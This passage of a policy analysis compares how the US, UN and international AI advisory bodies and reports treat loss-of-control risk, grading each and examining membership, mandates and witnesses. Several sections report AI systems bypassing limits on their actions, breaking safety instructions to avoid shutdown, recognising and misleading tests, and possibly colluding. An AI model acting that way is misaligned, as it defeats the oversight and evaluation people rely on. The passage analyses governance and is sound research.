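The passage also got little support from outside. Two CSER researchers, Avin and Belfield, answered the consultation with *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, which did not take up the section on general AI and concentrated on misuse and security. Among other measures, they suggested "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and assessing the risks of some AI research before publishing it. They may have thought these proposals had a better chance of being adopted. A panel can also recommend such measures without agreeing on whether general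 AI will ever exist.

The group's task probably also weakened the case for the passage. The Commission had asked for practical guidance for organisations that build or use AI. A bank can check its loan-assessment program for bias, but it can do nothing about a future system that redesigns itself. A member could have thought the danger was real and still wanted it covered in another document. Smuha reports that most members accepted the need to assess long-term risks, which is consistent with this, although she describes the argument as being about whether the danger was real, not where to discuss it.

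A panel made up only of the group's academics would not obviously have done better. It would have had no dispute with company representatives over red lines, but Metzinger, Dignum and Floridi would still have been members, with the same deadline and instructions.

Opinion outside the group changed quickly over the next few years. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) records "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of general AI and reduce its risks well before anyone develops it. The group's own draft is a fairer standard for the 2019 text than expert opinion from four years and several generations of models later. The members described in the December 2018 draft how a self-improving system might go wrong, but in April 2019 they wrote that many people thought such a system unrealistic, without giving a reason.

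## AI advisory bodies in the United States

In October 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, published two documents on severe AI risks. In one, two sentences long, the committee warned against letting arguments about existential risk distract from other matters. In the other, a set of findings, it described how AI systems might get around the limits people place on them. The same committee issued both under the same law, so its overall makeup cannot explain the difference between them.

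Two other American bodies have had a larger share of company executives. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board lasted from April 2024 to January 2025. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has had its current members since March 2026.

| | NAIAC | Homeland Security board | PCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 23 (in 2024) | 22 | 13, plus two co-chairs |
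| Members from companies | 11, plus the head of a trade association | 13 | 13 |
| Main subject | 13 topics set by Congress | AI in critical infrastructure | New technology and American workers |
| Status in December 2026 | Exists in law, apparently inactive | Closed | Active |

### The national committee's members, duties and staff

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the committee's 23 members and their employers. Eleven worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and a twelfth ran a software trade association. Six were academics, four ran non-profit organisations, and one came from a trade union federation. Business held 52% of the seats, so stakeholders were a majority even without counting the non-profits and the union.

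Four of the eleven company members had jobs in ethics, privacy or trust, such as IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Their daily work would have made them more familiar with biased or intrusive systems than with models that evade shutdown. Others had technical posts, including a distinguished scientist at Microsoft Research. Another member, Jack Clark, had co-founded Anthropic, which says it exists partly because advanced AI could be catastrophic.

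Congress gave the committee 13 topics. Five concern the running of the National AI Initiative, the federal programme that coordinates AI research, and others cover competitiveness, the workforce and international cooperation. The third is the state of AI science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence", and the tenth is whether the Initiative deals adequately with safety and security. These two topics gave NAIAC clearer grounds to discuss loss of control than the National Security Commission on AI had received, so the law would not explain the subject's absence from a NAIAC report.

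The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, administered the committee. In the *Year-Two Insights Report*, the members thank five NIST employees by name, and the staff of their own organisations "who support our work". Google can lend an executive several policy specialists to read drafts and suggest wording, while a small charity may have nobody to spare. The committee did not publish who drafted what, so it is impossible to know how much this difference in staff support mattered.

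NIST also had something to gain from the advice. The committee repeatedly urged agencies to adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risks. In December 2023 it recommended an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, a month after NIST had launched one, and it later asked for more money for both. This pattern fits the idea that secretariats shape reports. But NIST was already the government's main centre for AI testing, so members could have reached the same view without prompting.

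### Two documents from October 2023

NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) opens by stating that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society. The committee cited no hearing and no evidence that either was happening. A later experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that such arguments distract individuals from existing risks.

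Critics of stakeholder panels could find more support in the second sentence than the first, because it does nothing for people whom AI has already harmed and keeps attention on AI's benefits, which many of the members' employers sell. This is only a reason for suspicion, since a doctor or a climate scientist might also worry that fear of AI would delay useful work.

NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) presents four findings from a public hearing that the committee's AI Futures working group held on 3 August 2023. One finding is about catastrophic risks, and the document discusses loss of control several times. The group warned that AI systems may devise ways to bypass the measures that limit their actions. It also reported concerns that more capable AI could do things its developers do not fully understand. It listed superintelligent AI "acting in ways misaligned with human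 values" among the long-term risks.

The group also passed on remedies that experts had suggested, including "kill switches" for rogue AIs, licences for certain systems, and classified research on accidental loss of control.

The findings rate as "explained" for loss of control on the recognition scale. The group noted that experts disagree about which risks are real, when they might arrive and how likely they are, but it did not report how much the experts disagreed or what evidence divided them, so "assessed" would be generous. The group's mention of a "dual need" for open and classified research supports the top grade only weakly, because it appears in a list of other people's suggestions. NIST's *NAIAC*, an archive list of the committee's work, also lists the findings under "non-decisional documents", separately from the recommendations.

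The group's footnotes gave weak support for its claims about risk. For the claim that an AI system might find loopholes in its own safety measures, it cited a *New York Times* article about researchers, rather than AI systems, bypassing chatbots' safety controls. For the concern about AI acting unpredictably, it cited a *Forbes* page of AI statistics. It cited Senate testimony by two of the hearing's witnesses only to support remedies. An official who doubted the danger would have found little in these sources to change their mind.

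The two documents are compatible, since a member could fear loss of control and still want the government to deal with biased recruitment tools first. But the short statement is one-sided because it contains no request that officials keep preparing for severe risks while they deal with existing ones.

### What the hearing changed

The August hearing had three witnesses: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known scientists who warn about loss of control. The hearing's title was "Harnessing AI for the Benefit of Humanity", so loss of control probably got into the findings because of who spoke rather than because the agenda required it.

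The *Year-Two Insights Report* lists 77 speakers at the committee's public briefings between June 2023 and April 2024, of whom Bengio, Russell and Rossi made up about 4%. In June 2023 alone, 27 people spoke on behalf of civil rights groups, unions, associations of under-represented technologists and similar organisations. The hearing with Bengio, Russell and Rossi still produced a document that named catastrophic risks, presumably because a working group had the job of writing one.

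Hearings may also help with the hidden-profile problem, in which groups neglect information that only one member has. When two eminent scientists explain a danger at a hearing, every member who attends learns about it.

The committee's annual summary omitted some of the risks described in its findings. The *Year-Two Insights Report*, which covers a year's work for the president, shortens the findings to a few lines and gives "destabilization of democracy" as its only example of a catastrophic risk. It mentions the circumvention of safety measures, but not that an AI system might be what circumvents them. It quotes both sentences of the statement on existential risk in full. Someone who read only this report would learn that the committee worried about excessive talk of existential risk, but not why anyone feared it.

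This is partly because a two-sentence statement is easier to reprint than seven pages of findings, but the effect on the reader is the same.

The committee also made firm recommendations that did not name severe risks but could help address them. In October 2023 it proposed a rapid response team to monitor AI risks, and in November it proposed a trial system for developers and users to report harmful events. If a model evaded its operators' controls, the government might learn of it through such a system. The recognition scale does not count these recommendations, so it somewhat understates the committee's usefulness.

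### The AI safety findings of May 2024

The committee came back to the subject in March 2024 with two panels on AI safety. This time the Safety, Trust, and Rights working group prepared the document, and 15 witnesses spoke. They included Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and several specialists in how institutions use AI. Neither Bengio nor Russell was among them.

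NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) argues for a broad view of the field. The working group pointed out that people can use a technically sound system to do harm, and that disasters such as Chernobyl and the 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse had organisational as well as technical causes. It reported that 86% of generative AI evaluations assessed what systems can do, not how people use them or how they affect society. It therefore wanted the government to fund more research on use and social effects.

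That percentage shows that researchers neglected AI's social effects, but they may not have studied dangerous capabilities well either. Most capability tests have nothing to do with weapons or shutdown, and a test might instead measure whether a model can summarise a contract.

The group wrote that the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative", and cited statements by two witnesses, Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. It also noted that experts disagreed about how much advanced models add to the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its coverage of help with building weapons therefore counts as at least "assessed", although it is brief.

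Loss of control does not appear by name. The group did discuss alignment (work to make a system's outputs match what its designers intended) and called it sensible but hard to measure. A minister's adviser new to the field would not count this as a mention of loss of control, though someone who already knew why researchers study alignment might.

| NAIAC document | What it contains on loss of control | Grade |
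|---|---|---|
| Statement on existential risk, October 2023 | Refers to existential risk without naming a cause | Absent |
| Findings on future risks, October 2023 | AI that bypasses limits on its actions, with experts' proposed remedies | Explained |
| AI safety findings, May 2024 | A passage on alignment, and a general remark on catastrophic risks | Absent, or arguably mentioned |
| Draft report, January 2025 | Nothing | Absent |

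The two working groups are useful to compare because industry had the same share of each. By April 2024 the AI Futures group had six members, four of them from companies, and four of the six contributors to the safety findings were also from companies. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft was in both groups. If company members were the reason documents left out loss of control, the two groups should have treated it alike. However, the Futures group's member list dates from six months after its findings, and the committee had reorganised its groups during the year, so the membership may have changed.

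The witnesses are a better explanation, because each group's document largely repeats their views. The Futures group heard from two scientists who feared loss of control, and it wrote about that risk. The safety group heard from two who considered catastrophic risks speculative, and it described them that way. Neither group weighed the other's witnesses against its own, although the same committee approved both documents. It would have been easy to invite Russell and Narayanan to the same session and ask each what evidence would change his mind.

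This does not explain why the groups chose the witnesses they did. Members may have picked people they already agreed with, in which case the members' own views caused the difference and the witnesses only provided support for them. The questions also differed, since "future risks" invites speculation, while "AI safety" was then becoming the responsibility of a new government institute that needed practical advice.

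Calling the evidence speculative was defensible in May 2024, though two witnesses are weak support for that judgement. The group's recommendations were also reasonable. Poor evidence about a severe danger is a reason to look for better evidence, and the group asked the AI Safety Institute to cover long-term risks and advanced models as well as everyday ones. It warned against concentrating on any single kind of risk "at the expense of others", which is fairer than the statement of the previous October because it applies whichever kind of risk is favoured.

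### A draft for a new president

On 28 January 2025, the committee voted for a draft report to the new Trump administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The draft covers ten areas, including the workforce, education, health, small business, law enforcement and governance, which includes safety. None of the ten is about progress towards artificial general intelligence, which is mentioned in the appendix that reproduces the committee's legal duties.

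In this draft NAIAC did not mention loss of control. It asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, whose budget was about $10 million, and compared this with the roughly $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years. Annual investment was therefore about 5,800 times the institute's budget. But NAIAC argued for safety testing mainly on commercial grounds, saying that without assurances about safety, investors and customers would not trust AI and the market would struggle. Elsewhere it listed "fear of AI" as a barrier to adoption.

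The committee wrote that it had developed the recommendations to align with the administration's stated priorities, and it cited Trump's earlier executive orders in footnotes to support its main themes. The law had not changed since 2023, and its list of topics still included artificial general intelligence, but the administration receiving the advice had changed. This is good evidence that advisory bodies follow their sponsors. Here the sponsor did not have to do anything, because the members anticipated what it would want.

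More charitably, members who cared about severe risks may have thought that a new administration would more readily fund a safety institute if they presented it as good for business. A larger institute could then have studied loss of control without the committee having used the term. If so, a committee's published text may reveal little about what its members believed.

The committee seems to have done nothing since. In mid-2025, its official web page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings. The committee still exists in law, as the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the chapter on the AI Initiative include it. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a January 2026 House subcommittee hearing held to prepare for renewing the law that created NAIAC. Congress could use that renewal to revive NAIAC,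 change its topics or abolish it.

### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security set up a board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, airlines and banks. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Five came from civil rights, research and advocacy organisations, three held public office, and one, Fei-Fei Li, was a computer scientist at Stanford. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chaired the board and said he wanted practical solutions rather than theory.

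In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework developed with the board. It divides responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It sorts the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. Based on those three categories alone, loss of control would count as "absent". But under the framework, developers should also test their models for dangerous capabilities, and such tests might reveal a system that could evade its operators.

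The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic thus helped to produce a document recommending that developers look for severe risks. This is only weak evidence against the idea that executives keep such risks out of advisory documents, because compliance was voluntary and both companies were already running tests of this kind, so complying required almost nothing new. The evidence would be much stronger if they had helped to produce a recommendation that regulators block models that fail these tests.

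What the board wrote is also poor evidence of how its membership affected its views, because it was working under a set mandate and the chair's instructions. An electricity company needs to know what to do if an AI tool misreads the load on its network, but it cannot prevent a developer from losing control of a future model. A board of university scientists with the same brief might well have written something similar.

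The board produced little else before its work ended in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees. NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reports that former members of other committees the administration closed or suspended say agencies such as NASA are now less accountable to the public.

### The president's science council

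Of the three bodies, only PCAST is now active. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt have had some kind of science council, and each president appoints their own members. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. The co-chairs are David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The council may grow to 24 members.

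Only one of the council's 13 members is an academic, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026). He is John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics and also co-founded a quantum computing company. At least eight of the others run, founded or invest in companies that build AI, chips or data centres, so most of the council's members have a stake in the AI industry.

Members from other industries may also profit from AI's growth. Jacob DeWitte's company, Oklo, develops nuclear reactors, and data centres need a lot of electricity. R&D World values his family's 21,524,558 shares at about $981 million, based on a price of $45.58 each. A rule that delayed new data centres could cost him far more than any consulting fee in the drug committee studies.

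The previous council was very different. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) lists 27 members present in May 2023, including the mathematician Terence Tao, the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and Saul Perlmutter, and the climate scientist Inez Fung. The council also had a few industry members, including Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, who also sat on the Homeland Security board and is on the present council. The 2023 council had its own executive director and staff, whereas the White House named no staff when it announced the new members. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) observes that the new members appear more narrowly focused on developing technology.

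The new council does have expertise. Su is an electrical engineer, Brin trained as a computer scientist, and several members can find out how their companies' unreleased models behave in tests, which no professor could do without permission. Huang may know as much as anyone about questions such as how fast AI computing power will grow. But these members also have more to lose from strict rules than almost anyone else.

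An expert chip designer on the council may not have followed research on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. An executive who has seen alarming results inside a company may be unable to share them with a council that includes the heads of competing companies. A safety researcher employed by one of those companies might be more useful than its founder, but the White House appointed founders, chief executives and investors.

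The White House said the council would focus first on what new technologies mean for American workers, rather than on AI risk. Sacks added that it would help to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. A report on jobs and competition that left out loss of control would therefore have been what the White House had asked for.

PCAST's assignment changed in October 2026, when a White House task force on AI, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, agreed at its first meeting to commission a report from the council on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase could mean keeping AI systems under human control, or deciding who may use powerful models and who pays when they cause harm.

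Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has 120 days for its own work. Counted from the meeting on 15 October, that period ends in mid-February 2027. As of early December 2026, PCAST does not appear to have published its report or anything else on AI risk, so there is no advice to assess yet.

The task force's forthcoming report will be an unusually good test of whether a panel's mandate or its makeup matters more, because almost all the panel's members have a stake in AI and they have been explicitly told to examine severe risks. If the mandate matters most, the report should seriously address biological weapons, as well as loss of control if the task force meant severe risks to include it. Critics of stakeholder panels would expect the report to describe the dangers more fully than the remedies. The most important section will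 be the one on who tests a new model before release, and whether a failed test would stop Google, Meta or any other member's company from releasing it.

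## United Nations bodies and the International AI Safety Report

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members came from government, business, civil society and universities, barely mentioned loss of control in its 2024 report to the United Nations (UN). In 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Critics of stakeholder panels would expect this difference, but it could also have arisen because AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, became far more capable between the two reports, or because the UN gave the two bodies different tasks. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, also leads the International AI Safety Report, which the panel used as a source.

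### A broad body with a near-term focus

The UN Secretary-General set up the Advisory Body in October 2023 for 12 months. According to the UN, its 39 members were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and came from 33 countries and several sectors. All of them served in a personal capacity, so even a company executive formally counted as an independent expert. The UN nevertheless calls the body "multi-stakeholder". Without a count of members by sector, it is safer to call the body "mixed" than "stakeholder-heavy".

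The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was set up to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office. None of the seven proposals calls for action on loss of control, although the scientific panel was meant to report on new risks as they emerged.

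During their consultations, the members met people who feared human extinction. The members replied that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and that they had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science and grounded in fact". This wording implies that near-term risks are the ones with scientific support. But a forecast of next year's job losses can rest on very little evidence, and scientists have good evidence about some dangers that are decades away, such as rising seas.

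The members called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and preferred to ask who is vulnerable. They sorted harms by whether they fall on individuals, politics and society, the economy or the environment, and devoted a page to children. In the body's survey on which groups AI might harm, 46 of 188 people named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. Asking who is vulnerable is a sensible way to find the harms that broad panels are supposed to be good at finding. It works less well for a catastrophe that would kill people regardless of who they were. The critics' point about risks without a constituency therefore applies to this framework as much as to a committee's membership.

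The members wrote that nobody understands AI well enough to "fully control its outputs", but that sentence is about how opaque the systems are, and an opaque system need not resist correction. In the summary, the risk chapter and the recommendations, loss of human control over AI appears by name only as an example in a survey question, so the grade is "mentioned". A generous reader could argue for "assessed", because the members published figures on how much the subject worried experts.

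They may have been more worried than their recommendations suggest. Their terms of reference required them to consider a new international agency for AI, and they discussed one with powers to monitor and enforce. They decided against recommending it for the time being, partly for the political reason that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. Their only comment on the danger itself was that such an agency might become necessary if AI's risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated".

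### What worried 348 experts

In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office surveyed 348 AI experts in 68 countries for the Advisory Body. It asked how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
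| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control ranked second from last. Only 16% were very concerned about it, while 51% were very concerned about damage to information. An official reading this chart could reasonably conclude that experts considered loss of control a minor problem.

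The 18-month limit makes that conclusion unsafe. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 10% over 20 years, spread evenly. That implies about 0.8% over 18 months, so the expert might well tick "slightly concerned". The figure would be lower still if the expert expects the danger to come only with later, more capable systems. The question also covered whether harms would get worse soon, not how bad they could be, so it was poorly suited to finding low-probability, high-severity risks.

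The envoy's office invited survey participants from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including people who had taken part in the body's consultations. The results may therefore reflect the concerns of people already involved in UN discussions. Even so, 42% is a high level of concern about harm within 18 months, and the members gave it little attention. They did note that one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

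### The scientific panel's members and staff

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025, following the Advisory Body's first recommendation, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by several UN bodies.

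The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She objected to the UN's role, so choosing different members would probably not have resolved her objection. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans: Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics expert from the University of Colorado.

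Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, describes panel members from universities as well as the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. That is nearly the same range of sectors as the Advisory Body had. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that one of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. The clearest difference from the Advisory Body is the selection rule, which required the General Assembly to appoint people for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields.

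The panel elected two co-chairs with different backgrounds. Bengio is one of the computer scientists who spoke at the US national committee's hearing in August 2023. Maria Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression and has campaigned against online disinformation.

Staff are less likely than usual to explain any difference between the two UN reports. The panel's secretariat belongs to the UN's digital technology office, which grew out of the office that ran the Advisory Body's survey. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text, and that they answer to the panel on its substance. The Norwegian commission secretaries who rewrote chapters between meetings had no such rule. Nine rapporteurs also came from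 UN agencies that work on subjects such as human rights, education and telecommunications. None came from an institute that tests advanced AI models, though nobody outside the panel knows how much the rapporteurs contributed.

The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation. No AI company is on the list. Fudan University's commentary points out that rich countries and a few foundations still provide most of the money for many international schemes meant to serve the global South.

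### How much space each harm gets

The members had about three months from their first meeting in March 2026 to write a preliminary report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report shows small signs of haste. Its summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but its chapter on the economy compares them with those of 1940.

Without its references, the report runs to about 39 pages. The figures below are rough, because many subjects come up in several places.

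| Harm | Approximate space | Sections of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, persuasion and damage to democracy | 5 pages | Two |
| Harm to human rights, children and cultures | 4 pages | Two |
| Harm to jobs and the economy | 2 pages | One |
| Cyberattacks | 2 pages | None, but a long box |
| Loss of control | 1½ pages | None |
| Help with biological weapons | A few sentences | None |

A panel appointed for its expertise gave most of its space to harms that people already experience. It described, for example, how a translation program turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. This counts against the idea that only stakeholders will raise such problems. It is weaker evidence about what computer scientists would raise on their own, because the panel also includes specialists in other subjects and has a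 journalist as co-chair.

The amount of space the panel gives a risk is a crude measure of its concern. The section on AI agents, which the panel calls "a governance step change", lists loss of control first and uses stronger wording than most of the longer sections.

### What the panel wrote about controlling agents

According to the panel, agents browse the web, run code and direct other agents with less and less human supervision. Officials therefore depend on tests before release to find out whether an agent is safe. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some have misled their testers.

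Suppose a model would break its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and follows its instructions in those. Its testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of tests (5% × 20%). They would underestimate the true rate by a factor of five, and running more of the same tests would make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

Testing agents one at a time also misses how several might collude or come into conflict. The panel wrote that having a person review the end of a process, or every step, does not automatically improve the outcome, and that people should concentrate on uncertain decisions and on work that computers cannot check. It also described a possible feedback loop. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress. Faster progress would make loss of control more likely, because systems that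 outsmart people are harder to control.

The summary mentions laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The panel later lists keeping agents controllable among the "unsolved problems".

The panel cites less evidence for these statements than it should. The paragraph headed "Loss of control" is 84 words long and has no citations. The panel cites a 2024 review on models that lie to avoid shutdown, and a theoretical paper from 2015 on the lack of reliable methods of control. It relies on recent experiments only for models that recognise tests. A sceptical official who checked the references would find less support than the wording suggests, although much of the missing evidence existed by July 2026.

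The panel treated cyberattacks very differently. A box of more than a page describes how advanced models found old flaws in widely used software. In one standard test, the best model could reproduce 83.1% of 1,507 known weaknesses, compared with 22.6% a year earlier. Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from a normal 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel did not play down these alarming figures. The contrast is more consistent with a preference among scientists for what they can count than with the thesis that they err on the side of least drama.

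### How the panel recorded disagreement

The panel's mandate requires it to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus, and it does this well for the economy. One group of forecasters expects AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others expect output to be 5% to 7% higher, and in one extreme scenario output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel adds in a footnote that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI, not about whether AI will advance.

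The panel gives no such range for loss of control. It says the risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy, but not how widely well-known researchers' estimates of an AI catastrophe differ. The panel also lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list, offered only as examples, includes malicious use of biology but not loss of control. A minister could take the omission to mean that the evidence on loss of control is solid, or that the panel forgot to include it.

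A note at the front of the report describes a "broad consensus" among the members and explains that no member has to endorse every point. The Advisory Body used almost the same words two years earlier. Neither report includes dissenting notes, so readers can't tell how many members objected to a passage.

The co-chairs did issue warnings of their own. The UN's press release (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", and Ressa as saying that the risks to "our species" are too high. They also published a personal message, and Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes them as saying that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks". Perhaps the other members would not have accepted such language, or perhaps the co-chairs thought a scientific report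 was the wrong place for it.

Formally, the panel may not prescribe policy, but it wrote that agentic AI "demands action", called for measurable requirements for human oversight, and wanted rules on liability and incident reporting that would stop people from deploying systems with "a potential for catastrophic harm". These statements narrowly qualify for the top grade for loss of control, "made the subject of a recommendation". A lower grade could be argued for because the panel did not say who should do these things.

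### An assessment devoted to risk

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned it with the support of 28 countries and the EU. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in early 2026.

The International AI Safety Report's organisers gave one person much more power than either UN body did. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the British government set the procedures alone and gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control. Writers drafted the text, and advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and dissent. A separate group of senior advisers included people from industry and civil society. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, put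 the team at 96 experts in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). That figure probably includes advisers as well as writers. The UK's AI Safety Institute supplied the secretariat.

The International AI Safety Report's mandate covered only the most advanced general-purpose systems and only their risks. The report therefore left out AI's benefits, as well as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect far more people. Ireland's adviser dissented from the interim version, complaining that its general tone was "excessively negative", and the objection was published. Because Bengio had the final say, a government could record its disagreement but could not force him to soften a warning.

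The 2025 International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction and explains how it might come about. It says that some experts consider it implausible, others likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Both this edition and the 2026 edition are rated "assessed" for their treatment of the risk. The report does not recommend policies, so it could hardly have scored higher.

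| | Advisory Body | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend international governance | Describe the risks of advanced AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects |
| Who settled the text | The members, by majority consensus | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | UN technology envoy's office | UK AI Safety Institute | UN digital technology office |
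| Grade for loss of control | Mentioned | Assessed | Made the subject of a recommendation, narrowly |

The Safety Report's lower grade is misleading. The report describes how much experts disagree about loss of control, which the Scientific Panel failed to do. A policymaker would learn more from that than from a call for action that doesn't specify who should act.

### Why the grades prove little about membership

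Much of the evidence that the Scientific Panel used did not exist when the Advisory Body finished its work in September 2024. The experiments on whether models recognise tests date from 2025. The panel also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown by a factor of 9 to 45 over the 22 months between the two UN reports. If the Advisory Body's 39 members had met again in 2026, they too would probably have written more about controlling agents.

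The interim Safety Report is a fairer comparison because it came out four months before the Advisory Body's final report. It already had a section on loss of control, so a lack of evidence cannot fully explain why the Advisory Body said so little about it. This is the best support in these documents for critics of broad panels. But the Safety Report's task was to describe the risks of advanced AI, while the Advisory Body's was to design institutions that 193 governments might accept. A group of scientists given the Advisory Body's task might also have concentrated on problems that every government recognises.

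The Advisory Body gave autonomous weapons a full page, urged governments to act on calls for a treaty by 2026, and wanted clear limits on machines that choose their own targets. The Scientific Panel said only that the General Assembly had confined it to non-military subjects. On this severe risk, the broader Advisory Body would get the top grade and the panel of scientists one of the lowest, because of the Panel's mandate rather than either group's judgement.

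Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, which cites the report's 2026 edition on alignment, on how far safety depends on developers' goodwill, and on the difficulty of waiting for evidence. The two documents therefore do not count as independent opinions when they agree about loss of control. The choice of one chair could explain both grades. A panel led by a sceptic such as LeCun might have produced a very different paragraph.

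### Carnegie's case for two reports

In August 2024, before the UN had decided what kind of panel to create, Pouget and colleagues wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, following a workshop with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They argued that no single body could do everything governments wanted from a scientific assessment. Including every country makes a report slower and less focused. Covering every subject wins support from countries that care more about AI's benefits, but leaves less room for the most severe risks. Relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

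They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, hosted by the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council. The two groups could share experts and hold joint events, but neither would control the other.

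Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientific process inside the UN, which they thought might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the political support that close government involvement brings. The UN chose something close to that process. The warning about dilution has partly come true, since loss of control takes up about 4% of the panel's pages, though the panel did not use mild language. The warning about political support is harder to judge. The panel won 117 votes and, according to the UN, briefs the General Assembly up to twice a year, but it lost the support of the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Letting governments edit the text might not have changed the American vote, given Lovelace's reasons.

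There are now two reports, as the Carnegie paper recommended. Their main link is that they have the same chair, which is one way to share experts but makes it harder to use either report to check the other.

### Oxford's proposals on independence

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) aimed to get both kinds of benefit from a single UN panel. Trager had also helped write the Carnegie paper. The proposal put 15 to 20 experts in charge of the annual report and barred anyone who currently worked for a company or government, or earned significant fees from one. Former employees could serve, so Jian Wang, who founded a cloud computing company, would not have been excluded for that reason alone.

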